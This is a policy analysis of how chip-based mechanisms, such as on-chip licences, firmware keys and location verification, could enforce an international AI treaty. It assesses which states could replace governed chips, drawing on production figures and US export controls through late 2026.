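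Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into seven that monitor the use of compute, six that verify claims about it, and seven that enforce rules. He rates each on a four-point scale. When sources disagree about a mechanism, he uses the more cautious rating, and he may give more than one rating to a mechanism that has several versions.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or commercial systems exist | Cloud billing records, on-site inspection, export controls |
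| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks by software, chip registries, attestation built on commercial products |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting computation on the chip, off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear route to a product | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

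Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. On-chip counting, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches still require research. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Even if companies began at the end of 2026, widespread use would come between 2032 and 2034. He worries that chip production may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to insist on the new functions.

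The enforcement tools he rates as deployable today don't act on chips that a state owns. Governments can restrict exports, and cloud companies can close a customer's account. Account closure matters for importers that rent computing power instead of buying chips, because a foreign provider can cut them off immediately. This has the same effect as an *m* of 1 without any special hardware. A state that moves its computing from rented servers to its own data centres therefore becomes less exposed, at least until its chips need licences.

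In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten asked whether a treaty could be enforced if its members wanted it to work. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips under control, preventing anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that as dangerous systems came to need less compute, the search for hidden chips would fail first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Control over known chips seems more secure to them, since an operator could cut the power to an entire data centre as a last resort.

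The analysis covers only technical feasibility and explicitly excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. This limits what it can show about a state that wants to leave. Inspectors can stand beside the chips, and an operator can cut the power, only while the territory's government allows it. Once a Gulf state or the United States had expelled the inspectors, it would control the power switch itself. Off-chip monitoring helps to detect violations but does little to raise *m*.

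### Who signs, updates and manufactures

Whether a mechanism constrains a state depends on whether that state can change the chip's firmware or replace the chip. Companies now hold most of these powers. Ansari, drawing on the RAND study, writes that the H100's security rests on keys fused into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. A Gulf data centre can inspect the public code of Nvidia's monitoring agent, but it can't make the chip accept firmware it has written itself.

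The same arrangement determines who can update the chip. Nvidia can issue new firmware, but the owner can usually decline to install it. An importer in a dispute with the United States could keep computing on its old firmware, although it would miss later fixes. An operating licence removes that option, because the chip eventually stops working unless the key-holder renews the licence.

An importer can refuse to cooperate with location verification and attestation, but it can't run either system itself. Nvidia controls the certificates and the service that checks them, and its location software relies on Nvidia's servers. Another body could run landmarks, but it would still need a way to tell which chip was responding. For licences, the chip's designers would determine which authority held the keys. An importer might bargain for a share in that authority, but the designers would have to build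 the arrangement into the chip.

A state with legal power over the designer is in a much stronger position. If the United States left a treaty that put the licence check in firmware, it could order Nvidia to sign a version without the check, and American data centres could install it. *m* would then be 0 for the American stock of Nvidia chips. No importer could do the same with its own Nvidia chips.

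The result is different if the check is part of the circuits and a treaty body holds the signing key. In Petrie's design, the public key is hardwired into permanent memory, so a firmware update could not replace it. American chips would stop just as the importer's would, unless someone found a way around the protection. The United States would then have to make new chips without the check. The keys in the old chips could not prevent this, because the manufacturer decides what goes into each new chip.

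A full producer can therefore sign its own firmware, issue its own updates and manufacture chips without the mechanism, while an importer usually can't do any of these. Real producers hold different combinations of these powers. The United States has authority over Nvidia but not over TSMC's factories, and Taiwan has the factories but can't sign Nvidia's firmware. China comes closer to holding all three powers for chips that its own companies design and make, although Huawei's chips are far behind American ones in quality and scale, according to Transformer. An importer may escape the mechanism by buying such chips if their maker has not joined the treaty, but it would then depend on that maker's keys.

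Sharing the keys could narrow the gap. Under one proposal, every party would have to give cryptographic approval before a large training run could start. Ansari rates this as speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what happens when a party does not respond. He also expects importers to resist remote disablement, which would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over a basic part of other countries' infrastructure. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of the states concerned and can't switch them off remotely.

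### What physical possession changes

All of these values of *m* assume that the protections work. A state that possesses the chips may be able to overcome them. Ansari cites the RAND researchers' warning that the security features on current chips, designed for shared cloud computing, do not protect the chip from physical attack. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that physical access may also compromise the keys used in location checks. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

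Ansari distinguishes companies, well-funded groups and states, and considers states by far the hardest to stop. But he argues that physical attacks do not scale, because even a very capable state would struggle to break into thousands of chips one at a time. If an importer with 500,000 licensed chips freed a few thousand this way, *m* would still be about 0.99. A flaw common to every chip would be much more serious, because it could free the whole stock and bring *m* close to 0.

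States with advanced chip industries are probably best able to overcome the protections, since they have the specialised laboratories and engineers. Ansari considers state tampering during design or production a greater danger than state attacks on finished chips, because it could affect an entire production run. Producers have far more opportunity to do this than importers. Physical possession therefore makes licences less binding on every state, but it probably helps producers more than importers.

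To counter attacks by states, Ansari proposes making tampering detectable rather than impossible, much as nuclear inspectors check their equipment for signs of interference. This could work well against a state that is cheating but wants to remain a member. It would do little to stop one that has announced its departure, because that state no longer needs to hide what it does to its chips.

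## Who could replace governed chips: production and trade figures

How strongly a treaty binds a state in the long run depends largely on how much of its AI compute the state could replace on its own, whatever licences its existing chips need. Nobody publishes that number. The nearest evidence comes from company accounts and market researchers, who mostly report chip counts or revenue. These figures can mislead because a leading Nvidia chip does several times as much work as its Chinese rivals.

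### The United States

The United States has the leading chip designers and buys more AI chips than any other country, but it makes few of them. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that TSMC's first Arizona fab was still increasing its output in July 2026, on a 4-nanometre process (smaller numbers mark newer generations of technology). The company was about to move machines into a second fab, planned to equip a third from September 2027, and had begun preparing the site of a fourth. The second should start high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Of the nearly 20 plants TSMC is developing worldwide, 13 are in Taiwan.

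Profits give a rough idea of how much of TSMC's business has moved to Arizona. *台積電美國廠獲利爆發 前三季大賺539億、年增逾10倍*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the American subsidiary earned about NT$17.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts the whole company's profit for that quarter at NT$763 billion, so Arizona's share was about 2.3%. Its share of output is probably higher, since costs are higher overseas. But even if its share of output were three times its share of profit, more than 90% of TSMC's production would still be outside the United States.

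The newest chips are among those still made abroad. Nvidia's Rubin generation uses a 3-nanometre process, which TSMC won't offer in Arizona until its second fab there opens. If Taiwan stopped supplying the United States now, Arizona could still make logic dies for the older Blackwell generation, but the dies would need packaging. The first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, which Nvidia and TSMC celebrated in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

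The United States depends just as clearly on South Korea for memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned 50% of worldwide revenue from high-bandwidth memory, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. SK Hynix and Samsung, both Korean, together have more than four-fifths of the market. Micron is American but has made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan.

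Other American sources would help only slowly. Intel runs advanced fabs in the United States, but largely for its own products. For that reason, TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, leaves it out of its ranking of contract chipmakers, as Yeni Akit's *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung'un ardından üçüncü sırada* (2026) notes. Elon Musk plans for his proposed Terafab to produce a test chip in mid-2027 and reach volume production in the second half of 2028, though he calls the schedule very uncertain, according to Observer.

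In late 2026 the United States could probably replace only a small part of its AI compute on its own. In the worked example of exit costs, a designer kept 30% of its supply when foreign factories refused to serve it, and the American share may be lower for now. But such a refusal is doubtful and would be hard to carry out, because Taiwan relies on American arms for its defence and TSMC relies on American design software and machines.

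### South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands

South Korea may be able to replace a larger share of its AI chips with domestic ones than any other state could. Samsung makes advanced logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, and it can package the two together. Rebellions, a Korean start-up, designs AI chips that Samsung manufactures and pairs with its own memory. The market for Rebellions' chips is tiny compared with Nvidia's. Samsung's production lines use lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, so Korea would struggle to expand its output, and eventually to maintain it, if ASML stopped delivering and servicing them.

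Taiwan has far more fabrication and packaging capacity than it needs for its own data centres. It is weaker in memory, where it depends on Korean suppliers and Micron's plants on the island. TSMC could keep printing Nvidia's dies from the masks it holds, but it couldn't sign their firmware. Taiwan's fabs depend on China for some materials. Observer, citing Reuters, reports that TSMC has begun looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth components because Chinese export restrictions could disrupt its supply.

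Japan and the Netherlands are stronger at supplying chipmaking tools than at making chips. Japanese firms sell much of the machinery and chemicals that fabs use, but Japan has little leading-edge production yet. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips at its second Japanese fab from 2028, according to 聯合新聞網, and the government-backed Rapidus has been aiming for 2-nanometre production in 2027. The Netherlands has ASML but no fab that can make AI chips. Like the United Arab Emirates, it could replace almost none of its AI compute if its suppliers cut it off.

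### China

Huawei shipped an estimated 572,000 AI accelerators (chips built to train and run AI models) in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The estimate comes from a report by the market research firm IDC, which Reuters saw and described in October 2026 in a story carried by The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). In September, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said he thought its Ascend chips had a larger share of the Chinese market than Nvidia's. Huawei gave no data to support this, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

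IDC's figures contradict Xu. Of the 2.008 million chips shipped, Nvidia supplied the most, with 678,000 (34%), while Huawei had 28%. Four other Chinese firms (Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon) together had 19%, so the named Chinese suppliers had 47% in total.

The count for Nvidia is uncertain. The company officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, and in May its chief executive at the time put its Chinese market share at zero. Yet American officials approved shipping nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese firms between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data reported in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, though approved chips may arrive late or not at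 all. IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted or whether it included smuggled chips.

Forecasts for the whole of 2026 show a much larger domestic share. In June TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers and internet companies' in-house chips to take 79% of China's AI server market, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). By August its forecast had risen to 90%, Tom's Hardware reports, and the investment bank Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to 8%. Estimates for 2025 also differ. In June TrendForce put the share of all foreign suppliers at 34%, while Bernstein put Nvidia's alone at 40% and a count of units put it at 55%. These estimates measure different things (servers, chips, high-end chips) and differ too much for any one of them to be treated as China's degree of self-sufficiency.

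A high domestic share of chip sales in China would not show that the country is self-sufficient, because limits on imports also raise that share. Washington restricts the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Beijing makes Chinese companies seek approval to buy the ones Washington allows. If no foreign chips arrived, the domestic share would be 100% even if Chinese factories met only a tenth of demand.

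#### From chips to compute

Huawei has published a roadmap to 2029, and at its September conference it brought forward the next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters. The table compares Huawei's main chips with Nvidia's, using figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Performance is in petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second) in a low-precision number format common in AI training. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read data from memory.

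| Chip | Release | Performance (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 10 | 8 |
| Nvidia R200 (Rubin) | 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

On these figures, Huawei's 2029 chip will do fewer calculations per second than Nvidia's 2025 chip, although it will read memory much faster. Huawei compensates by connecting many more chips, which uses more power.

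Nvidia accounted for 54% of Nvidia and Huawei's combined shipments in IDC's count. If every Nvidia chip matched the H200 and every Huawei chip matched the 950DT, Nvidia would have had 83% of their combined computing power. That share would be smaller if some of the Nvidia chips were weaker models made for the Chinese market.

Chinese chipmakers look weaker still when compared with worldwide production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also gives about 4%, on the very generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips this year, and projects a fall to 2% in 2027. At IDC's pace for the first half, Huawei would make little more than one million. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, forecasts that all Chinese vendors together will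 ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13% of the world market. That share is higher mainly because it counts chips rather than compute and includes Huawei's domestic rivals.

#### Fabrication and memory

Analysts disagree about what holds Chinese production back. One explanation is the limited 7-nanometre-class capacity at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which has no access to ASML's EUV machines. Fifteen Chinese chip designers compete for that capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). SMIC ran its factories at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, but that figure covers all its products, most of which are far from the leading edge.

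Epoch AI regards high-bandwidth memory as the binding limit on China's AI chip production in the near term, even after counting China's stockpiles of foreign memory and smuggled supplies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* earlier estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if Huawei had all of it. No Chinese manufacturer can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), and Huawei doesn't disclose who makes the memory it designs for its own chips. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, plans limited production of an advanced version. Only 20% to 30% of its chips meet specifications, against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to sources in The Standard. At those rates, CXMT has to start two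 to three and a half times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same usable number.

The memory explanation seems stronger for 2026, because SMIC could in principle move capacity from phone chips to AI chips, while no Chinese firm has spare high-bandwidth memory. If it is right, a treaty's ability to constrain China would depend heavily on South Korea and would weaken as CXMT's yields improved.

Some of the chips counted as China's domestic output have also contained foreign-made parts. Huawei got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, which it used in its chips in 2024 and 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder. Analysts expected that stock to run out within nine months. Huawei's higher shipments in 2026 suggest that SMIC has since taken over much of the die production.

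#### Training and running models

China's leading AI laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but run them mostly on Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Xu expects many Chinese developers to begin training on systems with that chip in 2027. If they succeed, China will lose one of its main remaining reasons to import chips.

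China could now replace a substantial part of the chips it uses to run AI models, but a much smaller share of those it needs to train the most advanced ones. How much it would lose by leaving a treaty also depends on what the treaty had given it. China would have few foreign chips to lose if the treaty left American export controls in place, but if the treaty let it buy Nvidia's best chips, it would have much more compute and therefore much more to lose by leaving.

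### A second supplier for importers

If China stayed outside a treaty, importers could try to buy from Huawei. Xu told a conference in September 2026 that Huawei could not satisfy even Chinese demand and had no plan for a full international expansion. But Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei sells limited volumes in some countries where demand is particularly strong, and another of its rotating chairmen told the same conference that it would offer the world a new option. Chinese policy also favours exports of the country's AI technology, so Huawei might put foreign customers ahead of domestic ones if Beijing wanted it to.

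Malaysia is the clearest case so far. According to Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, its government was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) but had not announced a supplier. If it picked Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI accelerators over American ones, according to a Ukrainian account of the same plans (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). Huawei was also competing to build a data centre for the Egyptian government.

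Huawei could supply a project of Malaysia's size. It expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Malaysia's whole budget, which has to pay for more than chips, is about 4% of that. The Gulf states want far more. An importer that needed 500,000 chips a year would take about 44% of Huawei's output at the pace IDC gives for the first half of 2026. Supply may be slow to improve. SMIC's head said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until mid-2028 or later, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

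The lower quality of replacement chips further reduces their value to an importer. In the worked example, an importer that found 250,000 replacement chips a year cut its loss after two years from 67% to 33%, assuming the replacements were as good as the originals. If the lost chips were Nvidia B300s and the replacements were Ascend 950DTs, 250,000 replacements would do the calculations of only 25,000 B300s, and the importer would still lose 63%. The difference in quality would matter less to a government that wanted to run existing models in its own language than to one trying to build a frontier laboratory.

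No other supplier looks independent enough. The Korean start-ups rely on Samsung or TSMC to make their chips, and AMD and Google are American companies that use TSMC. If Taiwan, South Korea and the United States enforced the treaty together, an importer could turn only to China, and if China joined too, it would have no supplier left.

### Chip programmes in India, South-East Asia and the Gulf

The importers' own chip programmes mostly cover older chips and the later stages of production. India's largest project is a fab that Tata Electronics is building at Dholera, in Gujarat, with the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip. It is planned to make chips at 28 nanometres and older, for products such as cars and displays. Other Indian projects assemble, test and package chips, among them a Micron memory plant in Gujarat and a Tata plant in Assam. Indian officials have spoken of an Indian-designed AI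 chip, but it would need a foreign fab, because none of the projects approved by the end of 2025 could make a leading logic die or high-bandwidth memory. Indian researchers and start-ups can cheaply rent about 38,000 AI chips from a state-backed pool, but these are foreign designs.

Malaysia's chip industry is much older, and its government usually estimates that the country does about 13% of the world's chip testing and packaging. Intel has invested in advanced packaging in Penang, and in 2025 the government bought access to designs from Arm, a British chip-design company, to help local firms move into design. These steps could give Malaysia a larger role in other countries' supply chains, but they would not let it replace the AI chips it imports, because it has no advanced fab and Intel's plant would serve Intel.

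Singapore makes older chips in volume for foreign owners, and Micron has been building a plant there to package high-bandwidth memory. It has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of data centres in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. But it cannot make the AI chips inside them and depends on imports. That dependence became visible in November 2026, when Nvidia halted shipments to South-East Asia under new American licensing rules, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

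The Gulf states have money but produce very few chips. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns most of GlobalFoundries, a large contract chipmaker, but the company's factories are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and it stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Press reports in 2024 and 2025 described talks with TSMC and Samsung about building factories in the United Arab Emirates, but neither company had committed to one by the end of 2025. Saudi Arabia launched a national semiconductor hub in 2024 to attract chip-design firms, but foreign factories would still make the chips.

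A plan to make leading chips would not free these states quickly either, since TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and was still equipping the second fab in late 2026.

### Rating the states

The ratings below are judgements based on these figures and apply to late 2026. "Yes" means large capacity for leading AI chips. "Some" means capacity that is small, less advanced or controlled by a foreign firm. "Older" means capacity only for older or simpler chips, including plants under construction. Key control means the power to sign firmware for most of the AI chips in the state's own data centres. The last column estimates how much of its AI compute the state could replace without foreign help.

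| State | Design | Fabrication | Memory | Packaging | Key control | Could replace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Some | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Perhaps a large share, with weaker designs |
| China | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | A substantial share for running models, less for training |
| Taiwan | Some | Yes | Some | Yes | No | Some, if it found enough memory |
| United States | Yes | Some | Some | Some | Yes | A small share, rising from 2027 |
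| Japan | Some | Older | Some | Some | No | Almost none before about 2028 |
| Netherlands | Older | Older | No | No | No | Almost none |
| Singapore | Older | Older | No | Some | No | None |
| Malaysia | Older | Older | No | Some | No | None |
| India | Older | Older | No | Older | No | None |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No | No | No | None |

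The bottom rows of the table support the claim that hardware-based commitments bind importers. India, the Gulf states, Malaysia and Singapore make no leading AI chips, and their known programmes would not change that this decade. Their only possible alternative to governed chips is a Chinese supplier with few chips to spare, which might equip a small government project but could not sustain a large data-centre industry.

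The claim that producers could replace governed chips is much weaker for any state acting alone. No state has a "Yes" in every column. The United States has the strongest designers and holds the most important keys, but it could lose most of its supply of new chips if Taiwan and South Korea refused to serve it. China could probably replace a larger share of its chips than the United States could, because years of export controls have forced it to find substitutes, but the replacements would perform much worse. On these figures, the Netherlands belongs with the importers, even though it is home to ASML.

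## What has happened where chip controls are already in use, 2025–2026

No state has yet joined or left an AI treaty enforced through chips. The nearest observable case is US export controls, under which the US government decides who may buy the AI chips that American firms design. The government rewrote these controls several times between January 2025 and December 2026, and other governments had to respond.

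Export controls differ from a treaty because the United States sets the rules alone, can change them at will, and promises nothing about its own data centres in return. Importers never agreed to the rules, so they have nothing to withdraw from and can only meet the conditions or go without the chips. The controls are therefore fairly good evidence of how importers behave when a producer sets conditions, but very weak evidence of whether a producer would keep to a treaty. They also provide evidence only about the embargo effect, the loss of future deliveries, because no AI chip now on sale is known to need an operating licence.

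### From quotas to licences

*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious version. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, India, Malaysia and Singapore, each had a quota of about 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027.

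TPP, the regulators' measure of a chip's power, is the chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the quota came to roughly 50,000 H100s per country, although firms that met security conditions could obtain more. American cloud companies that wanted a general authorisation would have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, even buyers in the favoured countries sometimes had to certify that they would not pass the chips on or rent them out to anyone elsewhere.

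These tiers followed alliances more closely than chipmaking ability. Ireland, New Zealand and Norway were in the top tier, though none of them can make AI chips and all three import them, as Malaysia does.

In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. Instead, it enforced the licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and for firms headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were outside the listed groups, so sellers could ship most orders there freely.

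Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) links this to the sudden appearance of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand on lists of the top ten importers of AI chips.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, to close this route. The press release, BIS (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

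Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence. An exclusion covers buyers and end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS chose the five countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting one other senior official (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

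A separate part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, at one site or several linked ones, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips at full power, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA (2026). A site of that size would draw under one megawatt, far too little for satellites to single it out. BIS relies instead on records, and expects exporters to document how each foreign data centre checks who owns its customers.

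The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get permission from BIS, even if the chips left the United States long before. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power, and had asked Congress for a new law, apparently because it believed it lacked the authority. BIS now maintains that an October 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. A Malaysian company that bought chips lawfully in 2025 to rent to a Chinese customer would have learned in November 2026 that it needed permission, and that American officials thought it had needed it from the start.

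This is a mild form of the risk an importer would run with licensed chips. In the worked example of exit costs, an importer with licensed chips would join a treaty only if it put the probability of an unjust cut-off below one-third. A careful importer would put that probability fairly high, since the United States changed the terms for Malaysia and Singapore three times in 22 months, though neither had broken an agreement. But no Malaysian data centre shut down in November. An operator that ignores the rule faces legal penalties and the loss of future chips, but its installed chips keep working.

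The table shows how the treatment of different buyers changed. Chinese-headquartered firms needed a licence in every country throughout.

| Destination | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Practice from May 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, the Netherlands and other close allies | Few limits | No licence | No licence |
| India | Quota | No licence | No licence |
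| UAE | Quota | Licence; from July 2026, none for approved buyers | Licence, except for approved buyers |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Quota | No licence | Licence, except for buyers with US headquarters |
| China | Near-total refusal | Licence; case-by-case review for some chips from January 2026 | The same, plus limits on renting chips abroad |

The November rule also makes it harder for some countries to design their own replacements. Chip factories and packaging firms need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of friendly countries can become authorised. Israel is the most notable country excluded. Malaysia, which is trying to build its own design firms, is in neither group.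 Its firms could still apply for approval, but American officials would decide whether a factory in Taiwan could deliver a Malaysian AI chip without a licence.

### Tracking chips abroad but not at home

Export licences depend on knowing where chips go. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to make diversion easier to detect.

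As first introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. A House committee approved a rewritten version 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, allows a year instead. It also accepts several methods besides location checks by a landmark server, including periodic audits at the buyer's site.

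Huizenga's text applies to chip exports, re-exports, and transfers within a foreign country. An American data centre that buys chips from Nvidia and keeps them in the United States does none of these things. Under the text's rule of interpretation, nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The United States, which buys the most AI chips, would therefore have no duty under this law to track its own.

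Requirements could also differ among data centres abroad, because the Secretary may vary them by region and by company. A company headquartered in the United States can certify that it has accounted for all its chips if it securely controls their operation, repair and disposal. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia might meet the requirement with such a certificate, while a Malaysian competitor had to run location software.

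The bill requires no kill switch, so *m*, the share of governed chips that stop working on exit, would stay at 0, and the chips themselves would not bind importers. The drafters relied on an incentive instead. Commerce would have to tell Congress whether to relax export controls for countries whose chips carry the tracking mechanisms, which would make tracking one condition of easier access.

The Secretary may keep a register of every exported AI chip, its location and its current user. Rehman (2026), writing as a layperson in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would make the register compulsory because it could help to verify a future treaty. She also objects to "periodic" inspections, which may give a cheat time to move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. But the register would cover only chips abroad, so a treaty body that started from it would know far more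 about India's chips than about America's.

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 4 December 2026. That day, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the bill's text or voted on it. The act looked likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

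On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", the specialist cloud firms that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. American neoclouds are exempt from the software requirement, so a company's nationality determines whether it has to report, just as it determines who needs a licence under the November rule. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the software if this helped its customers get approval for chips, but he worried that the new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

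### The Gulf states

The Gulf states obtained better terms by negotiating directly with Washington. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a partnership that included a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing there. The White House said the UAE had also agreed to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with American ones.

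Neither government published a total for chips. Reuters reported preliminary terms that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres there. That annual limit would have been ten times the country's basic three-year quota under the Diffusion Rule. Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

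The American rule of July 2026, published in the Federal Register, sets the official terms for the UAE. Government agencies there, including the armed forces, can receive advanced AI chips without a licence, but state-owned companies and government contractors cannot. Eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) can also receive chips for their Emirati data centres without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same access until 6 April 2027, when they will have to apply again unless they have become American companies.

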